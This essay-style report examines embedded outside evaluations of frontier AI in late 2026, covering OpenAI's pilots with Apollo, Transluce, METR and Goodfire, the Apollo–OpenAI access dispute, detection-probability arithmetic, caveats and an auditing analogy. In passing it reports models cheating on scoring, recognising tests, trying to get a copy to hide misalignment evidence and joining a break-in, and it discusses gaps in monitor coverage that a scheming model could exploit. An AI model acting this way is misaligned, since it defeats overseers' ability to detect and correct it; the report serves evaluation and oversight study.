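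For the same reason, letting evaluators choose would not fill every gap. METR would probably still study autonomy and SecureBio would still study biology. Someone would have to fund evaluators for the neglected domains, and developers would have to give them access.

The better argument for letting evaluators choose which risks to examine is that a developer can assign specialists only to risks it has thought of, and its staff may share an assumption that hides others. METR's freedom within the training run OpenAI chose partly solves this, because METR can follow up something odd in that run without first persuading OpenAI that it matters. But METR won't see the behaviour if it appears only in a smaller run.

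A developer could choose the subjects for most of an evaluation and leave the rest of the time to the evaluator, which would keep most of the benefit of the developer's knowledge. If a team had ten business days, two open days would be enough to try a few unexpected tests, though not to build a new test. The developer could also publish the requests it refused, so that readers would know whether a domain went untested because no evaluator asked or because the developer said no.

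## What "employee-like access" meant in OpenAI's pilots of late 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI announced four pilots in November. By early December one of the evaluators, Apollo Research, had publicly complained about how little it could examine.

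### What an employee can do that a visiting tester can't

A visiting tester usually gets little more than a copy of a model for a short time. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes one such visit in September 2026, when Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them.

A safety researcher on the developer's staff can open training logs and old test results without asking, including ones nobody thought to mention. If a score in a log drops suddenly, the researcher can read the scoring program and then test the checkpoint from that week. A colleague may explain over lunch that the drop came from a known bug, or that the team has worried about it for a month. Because the researcher stays on staff, they can also check the next month whether the fix worked.

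Not all employees can do these things. An accountant at an AI company probably can't open the training data, so "employee-like" means little until someone says which employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the one that proposed the three access levels, uses staff who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, as the comparison. It recommends that evaluators get any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should then share with them. Unlike an employee who already has access, evaluators would still have to ask.

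Two earlier visits show how much these freedoms matter. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

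### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged first. According to Charnock and colleagues, he said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and he considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. He committed to an ongoing arrangement. Altman followed on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links his promise to public alarm about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic's announcement. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

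Evaluators and researchers tried to define what the promises should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared six days after Altman's pledge. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as "highly privileged employees" to relevant systems, data (except customers' sensitive data) and physical spaces, and to be able to speak candidly with staff one-on-one.

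The signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control and direct contact with the company's board. Developers could redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Evaluators would need reliable funding, even after an unflattering report, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Some signatories work for organisations that do such evaluations, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so they have an interest in generous terms. Others, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have no obvious stake in the terms.

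Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 September. Apollo proposed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. It warned that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions. Even an evaluator with full access could have no effect on what the company does next.

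Anthropic promised an ongoing arrangement, which is a longer commitment than any of OpenAI's pilots. Its rule against evaluators holding equity in the company protects their independence but doesn't determine which systems they may open or whom they may talk to. METR's three weeks in March, six months before the pledge, are the clearest example of what an outsider has been able to do inside Anthropic.

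### The four pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works). The terms below come from the organisations' announcements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from OpenAI's statements quoted by Mowshowitz.

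| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | First of two planned assessments | Interpretability researchers |
| Models and checkpoints | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |
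| Question | Whether models covertly subvert oversight, and whether anyone could tell | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Misaligned behaviour in that run, including what OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | How to monitor, debug and align training runs |
| Further access | Apollo may ask to speak to more staff | Transluce asks and OpenAI decides | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access | — |
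| Publication | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions | A public report; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The pilots most resemble employment in how long evaluators stay. Apollo's six people would work 24 person-months, or about 104 person-weeks, roughly 35 times the three person-weeks that METR's project at Anthropic took. Transluce has much less time. Its six weeks include Christmas and New Year, and it plans to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because a fixed visit can't establish whether a correction still works after the evaluators have left.

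Evaluators have much less freedom than employees to look for information themselves. OpenAI selects most of what they see. Transluce gets some of the company's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from its safety cases. It can request more, but only if it knows the material exists. Employees often learn what exists from internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research nonprofit Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

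Needing approval also slows down an investigation. Suppose Transluce finds a strange transcript and needs four pieces of information to explain it, but has to see each one before it knows what to request next. If OpenAI takes three working days to approve each request, the four approvals take 12 of the pilot's 30 working days (before subtracting holidays). An employee with the right permissions might finish in an afternoon. Transluce can work on other things while it waits, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

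METR has more freedom to follow leads. Within the chosen training run, it can search records of the model's behaviour, look at what the monitors flagged and design new experiments based on what it finds. But if METR traced odd behaviour to an earlier stage of training, it might have to ask OpenAI before going further.

Conversations with staff are even more restricted. OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo's staff may talk to. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a manager has buried a safety problem would have good reason not to approach Apollo. On Von Arx's reading, only two of the four evaluators can really talk to staff at all. OpenAI answered that evaluators may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

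Goodfire is unusual in the group because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's researchers may well find problems that nobody else would, but the pilot is closer to hiring specialist help than to an independent check for the public.

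OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the pilots as giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that the company's researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Developers have sensible reasons to start small. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators will come across secrets by accident, and that developers may fear reputational and legal trouble from what evaluators find. They suggest that developers supervise evaluators, vet them and require a cooling-off period. OpenAI's published protocols include a section on cooling-off periods.

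These are good reasons for a limited pilot, but they don't make the access employee-like. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo called its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, before the dispute, Apollo had said the terms fell below its standard for a credible one. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from later in September, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

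### What evaluators can publish

The pilots give evaluators more control over publication than OpenAI's earlier contracts, which required the company's written approval to publish. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, though OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports a conclusion. Both evaluators can tell readers how such restrictions affected their findings. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential.

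Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in October. If Apollo has the monitoring records, it can find the gap itself and report it, subject to redaction. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer told it.

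The rule has a legitimate purpose, because engineers can be wrong and casual remarks are poor evidence. But it makes Apollo's access to records much more important. With broad access, Apollo could check most of what it hears. Otherwise, it would depend on OpenAI to confirm things that OpenAI might prefer not to disclose.

The restriction on Transluce is more serious. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so this rule could keep findings about the most worrying kind of model out of the public report. OpenAI does have a reason to keep unreleased products secret from competitors.

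Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Because the committee's members have authority over the company, this would partly satisfy Apollo's condition that findings should have influence. Outsiders would still have to trust the committee to act on what it reads.

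### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

Apollo's agreement listed four claims for it to assess in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems and the behaviours they had flagged, records of how staff had intervened in training, and researchers who could explain the context. Apollo planned one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and the detectability of subversion.

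In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions during the talks. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

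The statements conflict less than they seem to, because Meinke was describing the whole assessment and Chen was describing the access that OpenAI meant to give at the start. If OpenAI planned to begin with one part of one model's training and widen the access in the second stage, Apollo could have mistaken the initial access for all it would get. But in the reported reply, Chen did not confirm that plan or say what the initial access would have been. Even as a starting point, the access Meinke described would be hard to reconcile with the list OpenAI had published for the first stage, which mentions models in the plural and includes monitoring systems.

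The word "selected" in that list means OpenAI never promised Apollo every checkpoint or record, and a narrow selection might technically satisfy the agreement. This is a weakness of agreeing on claims and access separately, because both sides can accept an ambitious set of claims while expecting the evaluator to get quite different amounts of evidence.

Chen's complaint about timing deserves some sympathy, because companies may offer less if unfinished negotiations can end up on social media. But if Apollo didn't protest, it had few options besides walking away or accepting what OpenAI gave it. OpenAI had also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. And a complaint made before the assessment can still change its terms, unlike a caveat in the final report.

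Nightingale, which is not one of the four evaluators, sided with Apollo. In a memo quoted by Faisal, it wrote that the access was less than OpenAI had announced, which was already less than Altman had promised. It judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks on 5 December, so the access could improve.

### Which of Apollo's four claims could it assess?

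Whether Nightingale is right depends on the claims. In substance, OpenAI's November version of them is:

1. OpenAI's training gave models no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming fail to bring out any subversion.
3. No model has tried it while working inside the company.
4. If a model did reason about it, that reasoning would be "detectable".

Each claim is that something is absent or would be noticed. One clear counterexample would refute it, even if Apollo could examine very little, but confirming it takes much broader evidence. Suppose Apollo can see only one part of one model's training, with the checkpoints, data and records from that part.

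Such access is best suited to testing the claim about training incentives. Apollo could read the scoring programs and look for cases where the model earned a higher score by deceiving a grader or switching off a monitor. It could also compare checkpoints from the beginning and end of that part of training to see whether this behavior became more common. If it found a bad incentive, the claim would be false for that model.

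Even if Apollo found nothing, the rest of the training would remain unchecked. If one of ten parts of the training rewards subversion, an evaluator who sees one part chosen at random has a 10% chance of getting the bad one. OpenAI wouldn't choose at random. It could make the test much stronger by giving Apollo the part it worried about most, but Apollo would need to know how OpenAI had chosen. Clean results from one model also can't establish that OpenAI trained its other models safely.

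METR's pilot also covers a single training run, but METR is studying misbehaviour in that run, so the access suits the question. Apollo has difficulty because it must answer questions about several models and stages of development with evidence from one part of one run.

**Evaluations and red teaming.** Apollo could test any checkpoint it received, and with months instead of three days it could try many more situations. Results from a checkpoint at the end of training would apply to something close to the finished model, but if the checkpoint came from the middle, later training could introduce or remove the tendency being tested.

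Apollo Research had worded this claim more ambitiously in October, when it said strong tests should *suggest that the model has no propensity* for subversion. The November version requires only that tests don't elicit any. A model with a propensity for subversion could therefore satisfy the November version by recognising every test and behaving well. The difference matters because GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41–51% of samples during Apollo's three days with it. Records of the model's behaviour during real work would help, but those come from internal use.

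Access to training records is almost no help in evaluating how OpenAI uses its models internally. Apollo would need logs of what agents did while working for OpenAI's staff and would need to know which agents the monitors covered. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so an evaluator looking at a stretch of training would have had no reason to come across it.

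Monitoring records would be a start, but an absence of alarms proves little without knowing how good the monitors are. In monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, Apollo breaks the question into separate claims, including that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses models internally, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The gaps multiply. If monitors cover 90% of internal use and catch 80% of the attempts they cover, they catch

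0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

of all attempts, assuming that attempts are no more common where nobody is watching. A scheming model would prefer exactly those places, so the real figure could be much lower.

The claim may already be false for one model if it is read strictly. OpenAI told METR in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. Whether that counts as subversion depends on the definition, which Apollo and OpenAI would have to agree on before the assessment.

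**Detectable reasoning.** Apollo could partly assess this claim from a single part of training. It could check whether the model's chain of thought stayed readable across checkpoints, and whether the scoring rewarded or punished what the model wrote in it. It could also prompt a checkpoint to secretly work against its overseers and see whether a monitor reading the chain of thought detects this.

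But training elsewhere could have taught the model to keep such thoughts out of the text, and OpenAI has accidentally trained on chains of thought before. A model prompted to scheme may also write more openly than one that schemes without prompting. As with the tests, the wording has become weaker. In October, Apollo claimed that subversive reasoning *would be detected*, which requires working monitors and people who respond to them. Reasoning can be "detectable" if a careful reader could have noticed it, even if nobody read it.

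If the access stays as Meinke described it, Apollo could assess the first claim for one stretch of training, parts of the second and fourth for a few checkpoints, and almost none of the third. It could still publish a sound report by narrowing the claims to fit the evidence, for example by concluding that one stage of one model's training did not reward subversion. But readers who remembered the four broad claims from November might easily credit OpenAI with more than Apollo could check.

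## What a clean result is worth and what a caveat adds

Suppose Apollo finishes its pilot and reports no sign that OpenAI's models subvert oversight. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely Apollo was to find subversion if there was any.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), Apollo found no evidence in June that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The next month, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo's finding may still be correct, because Apollo had tested for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of models trying to solve a test. The finding was also comparative, so it would hold even if all the models were equally risky. But anyone who took it to mean that GPT-5.6 Sol would do nothing alarming was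 wrong.

### The chance of finding a danger that exists

An evaluator finds a danger only if four conditions hold:

- **Scope (S):** the evaluation covers the danger.
- **Version (V):** the tested version has it.
- **Affordances (A):** the evaluator's access and information are enough to bring it out.
- **Window (W):** there is enough time for the danger to appear and for someone to recognise it.

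If the released model really has the danger, the chance *D* that the evaluation detects it is

*D* = P(S) × P(V | S) × P(A | S, V) × P(W | S, V, A)

The vertical bar means "given", so each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The terms affect one another. For example, an evaluator with access to log-probabilities may find in one pass a dangerous answer that would otherwise take thousands of runs to find, so ten days might be enough only with that access.

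Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency. For simplicity, assume that evaluators never report a danger that isn't there.

| | Poor terms | Good terms |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is in scope | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| The tested version has it | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| The affordances can bring it out | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The window is long enough | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Chance of detection** | **22%** | **73%** |
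| **Belief in the danger after a clean result** | **16%** | **6%** |

To see where the last row comes from, imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous. Under the poor terms, evaluators catch 43 of the dangerous models and miss 157. The 800 harmless models also get clean results, which makes 957 clean results in all, and 157 of those (16%) belong to dangerous models. Under the good terms, evaluators miss only 54 dangerous models, or 6% of 854 clean results. In general, a clean result changes a belief *p* to

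*p*(1 − *D*) / (1 − *pD*)

A clean result multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − *D*, whatever the reader believed beforehand. This factor is 0.78 under the poor terms and 0.27 under the good ones.

Under the poor terms, each of the four chances is at least one half, yet the evaluators miss the danger nearly four times out of five.

The chance of detection cannot exceed the smallest of the four numbers. If the window gives only a 50% chance, half of the dangers would go undetected even with perfect scope, version and affordances. Adding ten percentage points helps most when the smallest number is raised. Raising the window's chance from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts detection from 22% to 26%, while raising the version's from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 24%. If the danger is out of scope, a clean result leaves the reader's belief at 20%, however high the other numbers are.

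Developers often cite several outside evaluations, but each additional clean result adds little if the evaluators worked under the same terms. In the poor example, the danger has a 28% chance of being out of scope or absent from the tested version, and in those cases no evaluator with the same scope and version can find it. Even a hundred clean results would leave the reader's belief in the danger at about 6.5% or more, slightly higher than after one clean result under the good terms. A second evaluator with a different scope or a later checkpoint would be worth more than many repeats.

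Nobody knows these four chances for a real evaluation, but testers can estimate parts of them using problems they already know about. OpenAI has built a similar test of how well its models do research. Six of its tasks measure whether a model that isn't told what to look for can rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI had found in its own experiments. If an outside team tried the same tasks and found the problem in four of the six, readers would have a rough detection rate for that kind of problem. The rate would probably be too high, because problems already found may be easier to find than those still hidden.

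### Why a positive finding keeps its force

If there are no false alarms, a single detection raises the reader's belief from 20% to 100% under either set of terms. Poor terms make a detection less likely but not less convincing. For example, METR's short evaluation of o3 left plenty of uncertainty about what the model could do, but it established that the model sometimes tampered with its scoring.

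If evaluators sometimes raise false alarms, the terms somewhat affect how reliable a report of danger is. Suppose evaluators wrongly report a danger in 1% of harmless models, or 8 of the 800. Under the poor terms, 43 of 51 reports are then correct, or 84%. Under the good terms, 146 of 154 are correct, or 95%. If the false alarm rate were 10%, the figures would be 35% and 65%. Evaluators can usually check a positive finding by rereading the transcript or repeating the run, but they can't do the same for a danger that never appeared.

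Limited testing is therefore a weak reason for a developer to dismiss a worrying finding, though it is a strong reason to doubt a clean result. The developer has a better argument if it can show that the finding applies only to the tested version, as Anthropic argued about the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. A worrying finding also establishes only that something happened, not how often it will happen in use.

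### What a useful caveat contains

A caveat is an evaluator's published statement of what limited its work. It is useful if it gives readers information they need to estimate the four chances. Caveats vary a lot in how well they do this.

Some caveats give quantities, such as the number of days or runs, or identify the version tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 specifies that SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with the biological content filters disabled. It also gives the counts behind Irregular's percentages. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0% score on the "Elite" hacking challenges came from nine challenges. A model able to solve 28% of such challenges would fail all nine about 5% of the time, so the result is much weaker evidence than the percentage alone suggests.

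Measuring how much a limit changes the result is even better. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a section on ways its evaluation could be wrong. Removing seven tasks that it found had problems raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this correction was biased upward because it had looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures.

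METR also checked whether its tasks were too easy to register a much better model. It calculated the score of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. That score was about ten hours, so a better model could have scored far higher than this one did. The report also lists risks that METR did not assess, including misuse, persuasion and the model's alignment, so readers know the evaluation had no chance of detecting them.

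OpenAI measured the error in one of its tests. It forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content by having the model write new replies in old ChatGPT conversations. To check the method, it did the same with GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories.

Other caveats give only the direction of a possible error. In its preliminary evaluation of o1-preview in 2024, METR found that the model did no better than the best public models METR had tested, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's abilities. Readers learn that the true ability may be higher, but not how much higher. That can be enough for some decisions, such as when a score is already above a danger threshold. When the score is just below the threshold, a higher true figure could change the decision.

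Sometimes the evaluator can't tell which interpretation of a result is right. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The accompanying caveat is that the model may be less aware of being tested, or its awareness may be less visible to evaluators. The caveat is still useful because it shows what further evidence would help, such as readings from a probe that detects awareness in the model's activations.

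The least useful caveats state only that limits existed. "More testing is needed" is true of every evaluation, so it doesn't help readers distinguish a thorough one from a hasty one. General advice to disclose limitations won't prevent such caveats. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises guidance from the French government's AI evaluation institute that evaluators with few resources should make their limitations clear in any report, but a single vague sentence could satisfy that guidance. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard has more specific disclosure rules.

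Suppose an evaluator writes: "Our testing was limited by time and access, and readers should interpret the results with caution." A more useful version, with invented details, would be:

> We tested how well a checkpoint from 12 days before the release candidate could carry out network attacks. We had eight working days and lost two to an API fault. The model refused in 40 of our 300 runs, and we couldn't read its reasoning. We did not test whether it can discover new software flaws. Its true ability at network attacks is probably higher than our score, but we don't know how the later training changed it.

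A reader now has some basis for guessing the four chances. The chance that the danger was in scope is zero for new software flaws. Twelve days of further training may have changed the model, so the version is uncertain. The refusals and hidden reasoning reduce the chance that the affordances were enough, and the evaluators had only six usable days.

The longer caveat reveals little that would help an attacker. The Canadian institute's guidance, in the same AISI summary, accepts that evaluators should withhold information such as jailbreak methods and dangerous datasets. The numbers of testing days, runs and refusals are much less sensitive. A developer might object to publishing the checkpoint's date, because OpenAI's contract excerpts treat unreleased snapshots as confidential. The evaluator could then write that it had tested an earlier checkpoint and could not disclose the date.

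Readers also need to know when a result goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes close to this. METR judged that further development along the existing trend would pose low risk for six months, provided there was no breakthrough or especially large increase in computing power. It projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, so anyone reading the report that summer could see that the forecast had expired.

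### What auditors do when management limits the scope

Financial auditors have a formal procedure for clients who withhold evidence. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers what auditors must do when they can't give a clean opinion on a company's accounts. National versions are still being updated. Ireland's new edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

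The auditor's response depends on whether an error is material and whether it is pervasive. An error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if, in the auditor's judgment, it isn't confined to particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or is fundamental to understanding them.

Suppose managers won't let the auditor watch staff count the goods in a warehouse. If this is likely to prevent a clean opinion, the auditor has to take these steps:

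1. Ask the managers to remove the limit.
2. If they refuse, tell the people who oversee them, usually the board, and look for another way to get the evidence.
3. If there is no other way, and an undetected error could be material but not pervasive, give a qualified opinion. This approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the problem.
4. If an undetected error could be both material and pervasive, withdraw from the audit. If withdrawal isn't practicable or the law forbids it, disclaim an opinion, which means stating that the auditor can't give one.

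An auditor that can't get enough evidence must explain why in its report. A qualified opinion can't use a phrase like "subject to", because the IAASB considers it "not sufficiently clear or forceful". Someone skimming the accounts will also see the heading "Qualified Opinion" or "Disclaimer of Opinion".

If the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI leaves Apollo with access to only one part of one model's training, subversion could go undetected almost anywhere else. Under these rules, an auditor in that position would have to withdraw or disclaim an opinion on the four claims.

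An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one item in the same report. By analogy, Apollo should not put a reassuring finding about one stage of training under a heading that describes an assessment of all four claims. It could publish the narrower finding separately, with a title that describes what Apollo examined.

Auditors may use alternative procedures, and if these produce enough evidence, they don't need to modify their opinion. METR did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol when it turned to benchmark scores from OpenAI, but an auditor would have to ask whether figures supplied by the client were good enough. The obstacle in METR's case was the model's cheating, not a restriction by OpenAI, so the part of the auditing standard about limits imposed by management would not have applied.

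The main weakness of the comparison with auditing is that AI evaluators rarely give an opinion. An auditor's clean opinion has a standard form, so any change is easy to notice. Evaluators mostly publish scores and observations, so there is usually no opinion to qualify. METR sometimes reaches a conclusion about risk, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it warned readers not to interpret that evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

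Auditors also compare accounts with an established accounting framework. AI has no equally settled standard for how safe a model must be, so evaluators would have to decide which standard a qualified opinion referred to.

Withdrawal is also a much weaker threat for AI evaluators than for auditors. A listed company that can't get its accounts audited faces serious trouble with investors and regulators. A developer that loses a voluntary evaluator can usually still release its model, and the public may never learn that the evaluator left. The audit procedure for limits imposed by management applies to those that come to light after the auditor accepts the work, whereas AI developers set most of their limits beforehand, in the agreement. A short testing window that both sides accepted at the start would not break a promise, but it would lower the chance of detection just as much as one imposed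 later.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would not require a pass-or-fail opinion. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Readers could quickly see from the level how much to trust a finding, but they would still need the caveats, because a single number can't show which of the evaluation's terms was weak.

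### What happens to caveats in system cards and news

Most people learn about an evaluation from the developer's system card or from the news, so a caveat helps them only if those accounts include it. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case to check, because METR published its own summary the same day as OpenAI's card. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* is one of the fuller news reports.

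| Point in METR's summary | OpenAI's summary of METR's work | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Three estimates: 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours | Omitted | Gave the first and last |
| None of them is a robust measurement | Included | Included |
| METR relied partly on information from OpenAI | Included | Omitted |
| OpenAI reviewed METR's text and could have blocked some conclusions | Omitted | Omitted |
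| METR might worry more if a later model showed fewer faults | Omitted | Omitted |

OpenAI included the most important warning, linked to METR's summary and stated clearly that the paragraph was its own account. But it left out the estimates, so a reader of the card learns that the result was unreliable but can't tell whether the uncertainty was 20% or a factor of more than 20. OpenAI also added its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training to be persistent. It had some internal evidence for this, but the explanation makes the behaviour sound more like a side effect of an improvement.

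The missing note about OpenAI's review matters because readers can't take a finding into account if it isn't published. Suppose that under the good terms in the earlier example, the evaluator has only an 80% chance of being allowed to publish a danger it finds. The chance that readers hear about a real danger then falls from 73% to 58%, and after an apparently clean result they should put the probability of danger at 9% instead of 6%. METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, so the effect in this case was probably small, but readers need to know about review rights to judge this for themselves. The redaction rights in OpenAI's embedded pilots raise the same issue.

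The card did include some other caveats, such as both explanations for GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate of voiced test awareness, which Transformer repeated. For o3, OpenAI left out METR's remarks about the short time and simple scaffolds but kept a warning that sandbagging would not necessarily be detectable in the model's outputs. OpenAI therefore kept some unfavourable material, and most of what it dropped in these two cases was detail about the conditions of the work, which readers need to estimate the chance of detection.

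News reports conveyed the main caveat about GPT-5.6 Sol fairly well, perhaps because unreliable scores were newsworthy. In July 2026, eWeek stated in a headline that the model's score depended on how METR counted the runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave the range of scores and reported that METR did not trust any of them. R&D World wrote that METR "could not produce a number", which isn't quite right, since METR produced three numbers but did not endorse any of them.

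News outlets reported smaller qualifications less accurately. METR wrote that the model's *detected* cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated *on its ReAct scaffold*. Transformer left out the scaffold, and The Decoder called the rate the highest ever recorded among all publicly tested models. METR had made no claim about other organisations' tests, and a different scaffold or a better cheating detector could change the ranking.

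A system card can also supply a detail that the evaluator left out. "GPT-5" was a family of models, with separate names for the fast models and the thinking models, which came in several sizes. When a reader asked which one METR had evaluated, Sato answered that it was gpt-5-thinking, agreed that METR should have specified this, and noted that OpenAI's card was clearer. Someone who read only METR's report could have applied its conclusions to the wrong model.

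## Does developer control of the terms bias what is found?

Any evaluation can miss a danger through bad luck. Bias is a more serious charge, because it means that the errors mostly favour one side. The case for bias in commissioned evaluations has four premises:

1. The developer has the last word on the terms.
2. Tighter terms make evaluators less likely to find a danger.
3. The developer gains from tighter terms.
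4. Readers give a clean result more weight than its terms justify.

The conclusion is that commissioned evaluations make models look safer than they are. This could be true even if nobody lies, but there is a serious objection to each premise.

### Whether evaluators can say no

Evaluators can decline to give a formal assessment, and at least one has. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little more without substantial further experiments that would take a long time, so it did not give a formal assessment. The card includes a statement, co-written by Apollo, that the testing is not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

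This prevented a weak result from being mistaken for a clean one, but it did not delay the release. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo got its first checkpoint.

Evaluators can also criticise a developer publicly and keep working with it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic has since started giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Apollo's public complaint about its OpenAI pilot will be a harder test, because Apollo made it while the two were still negotiating.

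Even a contract that lets the developer block publication leaves the evaluator some freedom. METR could publish any part of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depended only on information that is now public.

An evaluator can refuse to endorse a result but can't force the developer to provide a model. Evaluators may also turn down tests more often than is publicly known, since outsiders learn of a refusal only if someone discloses it. A refusal can make the public evidence worse. If a careful evaluator turns down a three-day test and a less careful one accepts it, the system card will contain only the less careful evaluator's result.

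### Missed dangers and false alarms

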